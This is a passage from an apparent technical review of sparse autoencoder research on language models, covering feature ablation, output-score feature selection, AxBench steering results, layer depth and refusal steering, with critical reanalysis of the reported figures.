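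The effects on the final output support this interpretation. Removing the median single-token feature lowered its target logit by 0.374 in Llama-3.1, compared with 0.0024 for Gemma Scope on Gemma-2 2B. Redundant features would be unlikely to have such a large effect. However, separate matrices cannot fully explain high recovery, because recovery was also 91% for Gemma Scope on Gemma-3 1B. Measuring Llama Scope's recovery with the embedding matrix in place of the output matrix would show how much the separate matrices contribute.

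Cho and colleagues tested Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1 and a related DeepSeek model, so its difference from Gemma Scope could come from the model, the SAEs or both. They did keep the base model the same when comparing Gemma Scope with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations across a batch of text. In 627 pairs of features for the same token in Gemma models, the BatchTopK features caused nearly twice as much disruption at later layers as the Gemma Scope features, but recovery was almost the same, at 67.5% and 65.6%.

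A further comparison at layer 1 of Gemma-2 2B tested whether the activation function was responsible. It used two more kinds of SAE with the same number of features. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of activations per token, while JumpReLU SAEs use a learned threshold, as Gemma Scope does. Ablating features from the JumpReLU SAEs worsened the target token's rank more. If restricting the number of active features explained BatchTopK's larger effects, the TopK SAEs should have shown the larger effect here. The result also depends on the measure, because three of the four TopK SAEs had a larger average fall in the target logit than any of the JumpReLU SAEs.

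In TopK SAEs, deleting one feature lowered the target logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 active features per token and 0.036 with 100. When fewer features rebuild the same vector, each one carries more of it, so deleting one removes more. The size of an ablation effect therefore depends partly on how the SAE divides up the activations. SAE families also differ in training data, decoder length and other parts of the training recipe, and the comparisons do not separate the effects of these differences.

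The same feature may also activate at different places in the text in different SAEs. When Noël matched features between pairs of Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer, their activations peaked on the same token in only 30–48% of cases. Noël also trained six SAEs from the same starting point and ablated the corresponding features in each. In Gemma-2 2B, SAE-specific differences between features accounted for 7.6% of the variation in the results when the measurement positions depended on the SAE, but almost none when the positions were the same for all six. Cho and colleagues average over every position where a feature is active, which should reduce this problem, but those positions still depend on the SAE.

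Noël found no reason to dispute their correlation of 0.81 between depth and necessity. But Noël also tried to reproduce one of their procedures for detecting single-token features, at layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, and found fewer than half as many as they had reported.

### How necessary is one feature?

The term "necessity" overstates most of these effects. The median fall of 0.0024 for Gemma Scope on Gemma-2 2B changes a token's odds by about a quarter of one percent. Even larger effects need not change the model's answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined features for people's names at layer 9 of GPT-2, in a task where the model must choose the right name. Ablating a feature for one name lowered that name's lead by 0.67 logits on prompts where it was the correct answer. But when the researchers ablated fifteen features at once, the model still chose the right name 98.4% of the time.

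Ablating other sets of features has a much larger effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine features reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating similar random sets left it at 93.6% on average. Across tasks and types of SAE, the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. These features respond to patterns in the prompt rather than single words, so results for single-word features may not generalise to them.

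Single-word features are also unusual in late layers. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that single tokens are the most common activating pattern in early layers, while pairs of tokens are more common later. Features for a topic, a style or a language could follow a different pattern across layers. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that ablating one French-specific feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output but left its comprehension of French intact. A test that tracked only one French word would have missed this difference.

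None of these ablations shows whether amplifying a feature would steer the model. Removing a feature may have little effect because several others promote the same word, yet amplifying it alone might make the model write that word. A feature that responds to the current word, such as "primary", may be necessary for predicting the next one, but amplifying it may make the model write "school" when the researcher wanted "primary".

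## Evidence from steering with features chosen by output score

Arad and colleagues proposed the output score as a quick way to find which of a model's thousands of features will steer it when amplified. The score is roughly the probability of a feature's highest-ranked lens token under a single, very strong amplification, and it takes about six seconds per feature to compute on one GPU. They tested whether features with high scores also steer well under weaker amplification, first by counting lens tokens and then on a benchmark judged by a language model.

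### Steering and measuring success

Arad and colleagues' intervention, which raises one feature's activation by s · a_max before decoding, amounts to replacing the residual stream vector with

x′ = x̂ + s · a_max · d

where x̂ is the SAE's ordinary reconstruction and d is the feature's decoder direction. Doubling the steering factor s therefore doubles the push. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also add back whatever the SAE failed to rebuild.

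Arad and colleagues steered on 50 neutral openings, such as "Once upon a time," and "The news mentioned". They tried twelve steering factors between 0.2 and 20 and let the model write up to 20 tokens after each opening. Their measure of steering is generation success:

success = (lens tokens in all the generated texts) / (number of texts)

When the "hair" feature produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess, but her hair was hers", that text counted as 2.

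They measured coherence by the text's perplexity under Gemma-2 9B. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log probability per token, so a perplexity of 20 means the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. For each feature, they discarded any factor that gave a success above 3, then chose the factor with the highest ratio of success to perplexity. The cap is probably necessary because a text that only repeats "hair" contains many lens tokens and is easy to predict, so its ratio could be very high.

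This rule cannot distinguish between factors for features that never produce their lens tokens, because their ratio is zero at every factor. Arad and colleagues print examples from three features with an output score of 0, whose top lens tokens are forms of "engineer", "machine" and "exposure". The supposedly optimal factor for all three is 0.2, the lowest they tried. The model writes about shoes, a would-be architect and children's breakfasts, and Arad and colleagues conclude that such features have no visible effect. But even the "hair" feature had no visible effect at a low factor, so the three examples are weak evidence of what these features would do at a higher one.

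### How much comes from depth and how much from selection

Average success across all features was about 0.5 to 0.6 in both sizes of Gemma-2. Among features with an output score of at least 0.9, it was 1.1 to 1.4, or a little more than one lens token per text. Most of the gain came from removing features with a score below 0.01, about 60% of the total, which raised the average by around 0.4.

As a control, Arad and colleagues removed the same number of features at random, ten times for each subset size, and saw no significant improvement. This is expected, because a random subset has about the same average as the whole set. But the control does show that the gain from choosing features by output score is too large to be a chance effect of averaging over fewer features.

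High output scores are more common in late layers, so the filter might only be an indirect way of picking late features. To check this, Arad and colleagues repeated the analysis on layers 16–25 of the 2B model and 24–41 of the 9B model. The table combines the results. The shares for late layers are calculated from the number of layers, and the success at a threshold of 0.01 is the unfiltered average plus 0.4.

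| Features kept | Share of features | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.5–0.6 |
| Late layers only | 38% (2B), 43% (9B) | about 0.8 |
| Output score of at least 0.01, any layer | about 40% | 0.9–1.0 |
| Output score of at least 0.9, any layer | not reported | 1.1–1.4 |
| Highest output scores, late layers only | not reported | 1.1–1.4 |

Moving to late layers adds 0.2 to 0.3, and selecting within those layers adds another 0.3 to 0.6. Depth accounts for part of the gain, but selection matters at least as much. The second and third rows give a fairer comparison because both keep about two in five features. In that comparison, choosing by output score does slightly better than choosing by depth. When the threshold is high, restricting the search to late layers seems to add nothing, perhaps because most features that pass are already in late layers.

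For the averages to add up, the 60% of features that fail the filter, with a score below 0.01, must still produce about 0.2 to 0.3 lens tokens per text. Some of these tokens may appear by chance, because the lens tokens of some early features include common words such as "have", "she" and "It", and the measure does not subtract the number that the model would have written without steering.

### The circularity objection

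The output score and generation success both measure how steering a feature affects its lens tokens. A feature passes the output score filter if strong steering makes one of its lens tokens likely, and it succeeds at generation if steering makes the model write its lens tokens, so it would be surprising if the two measures disagreed. They also share a prompt, since "In my experience," which is used for the output score, is one of the 50 openings.

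However, the result is not entirely guaranteed. The output score measures the effect on one token after one prompt at a factor of 10, whereas success covers up to 20 tokens after 50 prompts at a factor chosen partly for coherence. A feature could have no effect up to some factor and then make the model repeat a single word. It would then have a high output score but be useless for steering. The experiment suggests that many high-scoring features have a usable range of factors between these extremes.

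Counting lens tokens doesn't measure whether the model writes about what the user wanted. For example, the model succeeds on the "contact" feature if it writes "lenses" but fails on the "primary" feature if it writes about a teacher. This also weakens the comparison between depths, because an early feature gets no credit for steering the model towards a recognisable topic outside its lens tokens.

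Answering the objection requires a test whose target does not come from the logit lens. Arad and colleagues used such a test, on which SAEs had recently appeared to steer poorly.

### AxBench and the case against SAEs

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing ways to steer a model and to detect concepts in text. Until then, researchers had no standard way to compare SAEs with prompting, finetuning and other methods. The paper's main result, given in its subtitle, is that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

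The steering test uses a dataset called Concept500, with 500 concepts for each layer studied. Each concept is Neuronpedia's written label for one SAE feature. The model receives ordinary instructions while a steering method tries to make it bring in the concept. A judge model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it includes the concept, whether it relates to the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

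score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 2 scores 2, and one with 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An answer that just repeats "hair" therefore scores 0 because it is not fluent, and so does a good answer that never mentions the concept.

On instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B, SAE features scored 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. Prompting, in which another model writes an instruction to include the concept, scored 1.075 and 1.072. Even difference-in-means outscored the SAEs, with 0.322 and 0.158. Its steering direction is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on other text.

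A poor match between concepts and features could explain the result, and Wu and colleagues raised concerns about the quality of the labels. They also tried a variant called SAE-A, which uses labelled examples to find the feature whose activation best indicates whether the concept is present. It scored 0.186 and 0.143, almost the same as before. Choosing features that respond more reliably to the concept therefore did not help, as one would expect if the problem lay in how features affect the output.

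### Filtering by output score on AxBench

Arad and colleagues tested the same 1,000 concept-feature pairs, 500 per layer, and averaged the scores of the pairs that passed each output-score threshold. For each concept, they sampled ten instructions on general text, mathematics or code, depending on the concept, and let the model write up to 128 tokens. They used five of the instructions to choose among 14 steering factors, from 0.4 to 100, and the other five for evaluation.

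| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

These results partly address the circularity objection. The judge sees the concept's label but not the lens tokens, so features with higher output scores need not get better ratings. At layer 31 the steering score rises with each increase in the threshold. At layer 20 it rises overall but falls between thresholds of 0.001 and 0.01, and most of the gain comes at the last increase.

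Lens tokens may still have influenced the test through the choice of steering factor. Arad and colleagues refer to their earlier rule for choosing it, which uses the ratio of generation success to perplexity. If they applied that rule unchanged, it gave no proper basis for choosing a factor for a feature that never produced its lens tokens. Such a feature might have ended up with the weakest factor, as the three features above did. The judge would then find no trace of the concept, even if a stronger factor might have produced it. Choosing each factor by the judge's ratings on the first five instructions would remove this problem.

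The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Compared with Arad and colleagues' unfiltered run, the strictest filter multiplies the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The "2–3x" improvement in their abstract requires comparing with the figures from Wu and colleagues, which gives factors of 2.9 at layer 20 and 3.4 at layer 31. But about three quarters of the increase at layer 31, from 0.140 to 0.470, was already present in the unfiltered run, as was a little under 30% of the increase at layer 20.

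Arad and colleagues suggest two reasons why their unfiltered run scored higher. They had to draw their own sample of instructions, because Wu and colleagues did not release theirs, and a language model's ratings can be unstable. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while the original ratings came from a model in OpenAI's GPT-4o family. Their table nevertheless lists their scores directly above Wu and colleagues' scores for other methods.

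Another likely reason is that the two teams averaged in a different order. Arad and colleagues average each rating over the five test instructions and then take the harmonic mean. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and averages afterwards. Suppose one answer has ratings of 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another has 0, 2 and 2. Each answer has a harmonic mean of zero, so the AxBench average is zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which has a harmonic mean of 1.2. So a feature that sometimes makes the model ignore the instruction and sometimes has no effect can get a respectable score even if none of the answers are good.

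For any set of ratings, averaging first gives a score at least as high as averaging last. Arad and colleagues average first, which favours their SAE scores over the published scores for other methods. The factors of 1.9 and 1.2 are better estimates of the filter's contribution because they compare filtered and unfiltered scores produced with the same judge, instructions and averaging.

The judge's ratings can also be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that matched the concept, or came close, but received a concept rating of 0. In their small trial, Danish students seemed to rate some answers more generously than GPT-4o-mini did. The trial gave no clear evidence that the judge's ratings are biased towards one steering method, though it was too small to rule this out.

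### What happens to the concepts that fail

AxBench provides one feature for each concept. When that feature fails the filter, Arad and colleagues drop the pair and do not look for a better feature for the same concept. The filter therefore improves the average by leaving out concepts. It does not improve steering towards any particular concept, although the paper's title implies that a user who selects the right features will get good steering.

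This affects the comparison with other methods, whose scores are averages over all 500 concepts. The preprint does not report how many concepts remain after each threshold is applied, but its averages imply an upper limit. At most 54% of the pairs at layer 20 can have passed the 0.1 threshold, because scores cannot be negative and a larger share averaging 0.546 would have pushed the unfiltered average above 0.293. The real share is probably much smaller, as most features at that depth have output scores near zero.

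If only 100 of the 500 concepts remained and a user counted the others as failures, the average over all 500 would be about 0.11, below the SAE score that Wu and colleagues originally reported. Having few concepts left would also make the result noisy. With 25 concepts and a standard deviation of 0.5 between them, for example, the standard error would be 0.1. This noise might explain why the score at layer 20 falls at one threshold and then jumps at the next.

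The surviving concepts may also be easier for every method. A high output score means a few words capture much of the feature's effect, and a concept such as hair is probably easier to work into an answer than an abstract one. Testing this would require calculating the scores for prompting, finetuning and difference-in-means on the same surviving concepts.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) shows how much such a filter can contribute. Its main method uses an SAE to break steering vectors into components and keeps those that pass several checks, including one on how consistently they steer. As a control, the researchers replaced the SAE's components with 16 vectors drawn at random from its training set. In five of the seven cases where any random vectors passed, those that passed scored higher than difference-in-means. The researchers therefore attribute part of their main method's score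 to the filter, since anything that passes a test of steering will tend to steer well.

Liu and colleagues account for the dropped concepts in their own test of the output score. They used 500 pairs from Concept500 at layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B and plotted the average steering score against coverage, the share of pairs that a filter keeps. A useful filter should keep the average above the unfiltered 0.140 as coverage falls. They report that the area under this curve was 23.2% larger with a filter based on DAFI's descriptions than with no filter, and 30.5% larger than with the output score. If both percentages refer to the same area, the output score's area was about 6% smaller than with no filter, so at some levels of coverage it must have kept features that steered worse than average.

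This result conflicts with the improvement on AxBench, but Liu and colleagues used a smaller model, relied on answers generated by AxBench's own steering procedure, and had a competing method to promote. An average over all levels of coverage can also hide a gain at the strictest thresholds, where Arad and colleagues found their largest improvement at layer 20. Still, layer 20 of the 2B model is in the late region, where there should be many suitable features to select by output score.

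Jørgensen and Hansen tested a pipeline that matches features to topic labels from Stack Exchange forums, with and without the output score. At layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2 9B, they found only a "rather modest" improvement from using the score. Their features had already passed a test of how well they respond to a topic, so this result does not show how well the output score works on its own. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the score improved steering at a middle layer in each of three models. The evidence suggests that the score often helps, but that the size of the improvement depends heavily on the set of features and the steering procedure.

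### How close SAEs come to other methods

In the preprint, Arad and colleagues describe the filtered SAE features as "competitive with supervised methods", which train on examples of the concept. In the abstract of the version published in November 2025, they make the stronger claim that the features match "existing supervised methods". The table compares their best filtered scores with those that Wu and colleagues reported for other methods on the same model.

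| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |

LoRA trains a small set of additional weights for each concept. LoReFT trains a small edit to the model's internal vectors. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues proposed, learns a single direction that both detects the concept and steers the model towards it. Unlike these three methods, an SAE needs no examples of the concept, so coming close to their performance would be an achievement.

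Arad and colleagues write that the filtered SAE has the best score of any representation-based method at layer 31 and reaches 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. The layer 31 claim holds only if LoReFT and LoRA do not count as representation-based, since both score higher there. With those two methods excluded, the best score at layer 20 is ReFT-r1's 0.630, and the filtered SAE's 0.546 is 86.7% of that. The 90.7% figure comes from dividing by LoRA's 0.602. Leaving out LoReFT makes a bigger difference than this small error, because LoReFT also edits representations and the filtered SAE reaches only 70% of LoReFT's score at layer 20 and 62% at layer 31.

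"Matching" is therefore too strong for most of these comparisons, even before allowing for the dropped concepts, the different judge and the order of averaging. The filtered features score only about half as high as prompting. Other methods have also improved. Stanford NLP's public leaderboard for *AxBench* lists RePS at 0.892 and 0.624, and HyperSteer at 1.091 at layer 20, which is slightly above prompting. The same ranking includes the filtered SAE at 0.546 and 0.470.

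### Is it better to steer late?

On AxBench, the highest SAE score comes from layer 20 of 42, 48% of the way through the model, where the typical feature has an output score near zero. This conflicts with the rule that late layers are better for steering, which the experiments with lens tokens seem to support.

Layer 31 does better than layer 20 without a filter and at the three lower thresholds. Layer 20 does better only at the strictest threshold. Late layers may contain more features that steer reasonably well, while the middle layers contain a few that steer very well among many that do not. The difference between 0.546 and 0.470 could also be noise, because the number of layer 20 features that pass the strictest threshold is unknown.

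Other methods on the AxBench leaderboard give firmer evidence because they do not depend on an SAE having a suitable feature at a given layer. The table shows their scores at an earlier and a later layer of each model.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 (38% depth) | 2B, layer 20 (77%) | 9B, layer 20 (48%) | 9B, layer 31 (74%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
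| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, unfiltered | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

All four methods that intervene at a chosen layer do better at the earlier of the two layers. The concepts differ between layers, but those at the earlier layers do not seem easier. Prompting, which does not act on any particular layer, scores almost the same on both sets in the 9B model and slightly lower on the earlier set in the 2B model.

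Steering halfway through the model may work better because many layers remain to fit the concept into the sentence and the instruction. Steering near the end can do little more than make certain words likely, which is enough to produce lens tokens but not always a good answer. In Arad and colleagues' own run, however, unfiltered features did better at layer 31 than at layer 20. This may be partly because the steering factors they chose were too small for layer 20 features that rarely produce their lens tokens.

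The rule to steer late therefore only indicates where features with high output scores are common. Someone looking for a feature for a particular concept may be more likely to find it in a late layer, but depth alone is no reason to rule out a middle-layer feature that has the right effect. Running the output-score filter at more layers, and reporting how many concepts pass at each, would show how well the rule holds across layers. AxBench covers only two layers per model, and neither pair includes a layer from the first third of the model, where output scores are lowest.

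## Evidence from later steering studies on depth and feature choice

Other steering studies mostly support choosing features by their effect on the output, as Arad and colleagues did, but they give little support to steering in late layers. In one study, features from the deepest layers were the hardest to use.

### Steering towards refusal

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how strongly they had to steer with a single feature before a chat model refused more requests. From each SAE, they took the 300 features that were active more often on prompts from a safety benchmark than on neutral text. They then clamped each feature at a fixed value, summed the absolute changes in all next-token probabilities, and discarded features whose total change was below 0.01.

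Khan and colleagues describe this filter as in the style of Arad and colleagues, but it uses no lens tokens and is much easier to pass. A total change of 0.01 means only half a percent of the probability has moved between tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, all 300 features passed. The study reports no steering results for features that failed, so it cannot test whether output scores predict good steering. It does test the effect of depth among features that respond to safety-related prompts and have at least some effect on the output.

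To steer, they add a multiple of the feature's decoder direction d to the residual stream vector h:

h′ = h + α · d

They tried eight coefficients α between 0.25 and 20 and recorded how often the model refused on 100 prompts from the same benchmark. They scored each feature by the smallest α that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points, and counted the feature as a failure if none of the eight did.

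| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Features | Failed | Average α of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 20 | 48% | 75 | 3% | 4.25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 36 | 86% | 100 | 46% | 4.83 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 20 | 77% | 100 | 12% | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22 | 85% | 100 | 27% | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 47% | 300 | 0% | 6.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 72% | 300 | 0% | 6.71 |

In both Gemma-2 models, more features fail at the later layer, and the differences are probably too large to be sampling noise. No features fail in Llama-3.1, but its later layer is only at 72% depth, before the region where failures become common in Gemma-2. Among the features that succeed, the average coefficient is slightly higher at the later layer in all three models. None of the layers is in the first 45% of a model, so the results don't cover early features.

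### Could the coefficients produce the depth effect?

The residual stream vector grows longer with depth, so the same coefficient can produce a smaller relative change at a later layer. If the equation above is complete and d has length 1, the largest coefficient, 20, adds a vector of length 20 at every layer. Khan and colleagues give the stream's typical length as about 75 at layer 22 of the 2B model and 188 at layer 24, so the added vector would fall from 27% of the stream's length to 11%. Later blocks normalise the stream before they use it, so failures would become more common with depth even if late features were just as suitable for steering.

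Another passage in the paper implies that the coefficients are multiplied by the length of the residual stream vector. Khan and colleagues attribute the incoherent text at layer 24 of the 2B model to the coefficients pushing about 2.5 times as hard as at layer 22. This reading also fits better with other work. Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same SAE family on Gemma-2 9B, set features to values between 100 and 575. The median successful coefficient is 3 at three of the four Gemma-2 layers in the table, and without this scaling it would give a push of length 3, which is tiny by comparison.

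If the coefficients do scale with the residual stream, the steering push is the same fraction of the stream at every depth, and the stream's growth cannot easily explain the failures. But the paper's explanations are then in tension, because it attributes the collapse at layer 24 of the 2B model to too strong a push and the failures at layer 36 of the 9B model to too weak a push.

Some features may also fail because the text breaks down before the refusal rate has risen far enough. The rate is measured with a classifier that looks for phrases such as "I cannot", which would not appear in a reply that repeats one word. Khan and colleagues filtered out the most obviously broken replies, but at a coefficient of 20 the classifier still agreed with an independent judge only half the time. They argue that the failing features at layer 36 do affect refusals, because refusal rates fell sharply at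 a coefficient of −20. However, they used no stronger coefficient in either direction, so broken text might also explain this drop.

Across all coefficients, the classifier was almost always right when it reported a refusal, but it found only 57.5% of the refusals that the judge found. At that rate, a true rise of about 17 points is needed for a measured rise of 10, so some of the failing features probably did make the model refuse more often. The failure rate also depends heavily on the rise required to pass. With a larger SAE at layer 20 of the 2B model, raising that threshold from 5 to 20 points increased the failure rate from 3% to 30%. These problems affect every layer, so they could explain the difference between depths only if late features led to more broken text or more unusually worded refusals.

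A fairer comparison would scale the steering strength to something measured at each layer. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) does this on Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B by searching over multiples of each feature's largest known activation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method would be stricter, since it chooses strengths that shift the next-token probabilities by a fixed amount.

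### Next words and whole replies

Even if the depth effect is real, it doesn't necessarily conflict with the output score results, because the output score concerns one token after one short prompt, whereas a refusal spans a whole reply.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of refusing a request, and its first word determines whether it refuses. Raising the log-odds of a refusing first word by only about 0.4 would bring that chance to 50%. A middle-layer feature that represents the request as dangerous could cause this increase through the layers that follow. The same feature might have an output score near zero because it makes none of its lens tokens likely after "In my experience,". Conversely, a late-layer feature whose lens tokens are forms of "weapon" could have an output score of 0.9 but only make the model write about weapons.

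Khan and colleagues ranked features by how often they were active on safety-related prompts, which is evidence about the input side. This makes the second case quite likely in late layers. In a middle layer, a feature chosen this way may carry information that later layers can still turn into a refusal. Near the end of the model, it is more likely to promote whichever word usually comes next in such text. Some late features may therefore have failed because they steer the model towards something other than refusal. The paper does not report which tokens they promote, so this remains a guess. One could test it by steering with late features whose lens tokens are words such as "sorry" and "cannot". If late features mainly control words, this should raise the refusal rate.

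Steering at a late layer also has fewer ways to affect the rest of the reply, since Noël's ablations showed that late features have little effect on the tokens that follow. Late steering therefore has to act again at each new word, while the effect of earlier steering can spread through attention. The better AxBench scores at earlier layers are consistent with this, since the AxBench judge also rates whole replies.

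### Crowded decoder directions

Khan and colleagues mainly claim that the SAE's weights partly predict the side effects of steering. For each feature, they average the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the 50 nearest decoder directions in the same SAE. A high average means the feature lies in a crowded region.

Pushing the residual stream along one direction also moves it along any direction that overlaps with it. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a push of 10 along the first moves the stream by 4 along the second. When neighbouring features also promote refusal, they add to the effect, so a smaller coefficient should be enough. At layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, the rank correlation between crowding and the required coefficient was −0.546, so features in crowded regions tended to need smaller coefficients.

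As evidence for this mechanism, they report that the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with what they call the refusal direction. But this direction is the average of the selected features' decoder directions. Those features were active on safety-related prompts, which does not show that they cause refusals.

The correlation was weaker elsewhere. It was −0.29 and −0.51 at the first two layers tested in the 2B model, close to zero at layer 24, −0.33 at layer 36 of the 9B model and about −0.2 at both layers of Llama-3.1. In Qwen3-8B it was positive, at 0.28, because the 15 features that failed tended to be in more crowded regions. There was no correlation among the 98 that succeeded.

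Crowding also predicts the order of features much better than it predicts the coefficients they need. A regression on crowding and two other measures explained almost none of the variation in the required coefficients, which may be partly because they took so few values. At layer 20 of the 2B model, 87 of the 88 successful features needed a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5. Crowding could help someone with a long list of candidate features decide which to try first, but they would still have to steer with the features to find out what they do. Khan and colleagues studied only refusal, and a neighbour that helps with refusal might hinder another behaviour.

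### Descriptions, confidence and the output score

Wang and colleagues asked whether SAEs whose features are easier to describe are also better for steering. Their 90 SAEs cover six levels of sparsity for each design and model. They scored each SAE's interpretability by having a language model describe each of 100 features from 15 passages, then use the description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the feature. This score therefore concerns the input side. They compared it with the SAE's average steering score on AxBench.

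The comparison uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE in a pair always steers better and 0 if there is no relationship. The result was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, ignoring ties. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and slightly negative among those with 520 or more active features per token.

This weak relationship fits the idea that a feature's inputs are a poor guide to its effects, but the interpretability score is a crude measure. Ten of the 14 test passages are random, and most features don't activate on most text, so a judge that always answered "none" would be right about 71% of the time. The comparison also reduces each SAE to a single average, so the features with the best descriptions within an SAE could still be much better or much worse for steering than the rest.

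Wang and colleagues then propose their own way to choose features, called Δ Token Confidence. With their settings, it is

ΔC = log p_max(without steering) − log p_max(with steering)

where p_max is the probability of the most likely next token after "From my experience,". If amplifying a feature raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is log 0.25, or about −1.39. They keep the features with the largest changes in either direction, so a feature that makes the model much less certain can also pass.

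Unlike the output score, ΔC doesn't depend on the logit lens. A feature can pass by making any token likely, even one that isn't among its lens tokens. The "primary" feature, which makes the model repeat "school" under strong steering, could well pass this way. The table gives the average steering scores.

| Features used | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 3B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
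| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by ΔC | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Choosing features by output score raises the average by 71–80% at these middle layers. The Qwen result seems to come from the only published comparison of SAE steering with and without the output score on a model outside the Gemma-2 family.

The abstract gives a 52.52% improvement for ΔC over the output score, but the averages in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% overall. The higher figure may be an average of the percentage gains for individual SAEs.

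Even 30% may be too high because of how the subsets were chosen. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues tried subsets of several sizes, some with only one to five features from each end of the ranking, and kept the one that steered best. They then used the output score to choose a subset of the same size. Picking the best of several small subsets raises the average even if the features are random. If steering scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 between features, the best of nine independent random subsets of five would score about 0.2 above the overall average, which is as large as the whole gain from ΔC in Gemma-2 2B. The effect should be smaller here because the real subsets overlap, but a control with random subsets would show how much of the gain comes from this selection.

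The τ of −0.07 after selection measures how interpretability relates to the percentage gain from selection, not to how well the selected features steer. It therefore doesn't show that the link between interpretability and steering disappears. An SAE that improves from 0.1 to 0.2 gains 100%, while one that improves from 0.2 to 0.35 gains 75% and still steers better. More interpretable SAEs tend to start from higher scores, which alone could make their percentage gains smaller.

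Jørgensen and Hansen have evidence that the inputs that activate a feature can be a good guide to how well it steers. Their pipeline matches a forum tag, such as "baseball", to features that are active on much of the text in posts with that tag and on little of the text in other posts. They report that these features steer surprisingly well towards the tag, even without the output score. Their result may differ from that of Wang and colleagues because of what the features have to match. A feature that is active throughout posts about baseball probably represents the topic, and a model that represents its topic as baseball is likely to keep writing about it. We can't infer the same from a feature that is active on a single word, such as "primary".

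### Steering with many features at once

Some steering methods score each feature by how differently it activates on text that shows a desired behaviour and text that doesn't, then combine hundreds of the highest-scoring features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested four such scores at layer 14 of Gemma-2 2B and Llama-2 7B. The tasks were to make the model follow the supplied context instead of its own memory, write more positively and avoid toxic language. Success usually rose quickly with the number of features, then levelled off or fell.

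They also replaced the bottom 50 of the 100 highest-ranked features with random choices from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets steered better than the original 100. If all the features in that range were equally useful, about half the sets would be expected to beat the original by chance, so this only shows that the ranking is imprecise below the top 50. All four scores rely on when features are active, and the study did not compare them with the output score.

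Liu, Wang and Zou suggest that the rankings miss useful features because an SAE often splits one concept among several similar features, some of which are rarely active. Their method replaces some of the chosen features with close neighbours, by cosine similarity, of the highest-ranked ones. Across 24 comparisons, success rates rose by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 1.2. In a further test on Gemma-3 12B, the method improved results in 11 of 12 comparisons.

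These gains are small, but they fit the finding that features in crowded regions are easier to steer. In both cases, steering seems to work better when it covers several similar directions. Similar directions don't always have similar meanings, though. In the paper, one feature's description is about values in relationships, while the description of a neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.44 is about programming errors.

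The largest gain came from the toxicity task on Llama-2, where a high score can be misleading because any text that isn't toxic counts as a success. With more features, the same ranking method scored unusually high on this task because the model had stopped writing meaningful text.

### Features linked across layers

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, traced chains of related features through the layers of Gemma-2 2B by repeatedly matching a feature to the most similar decoder direction at the layer before. Switching off a matched feature often switched off the one that followed it, so at least some of these links are causal.

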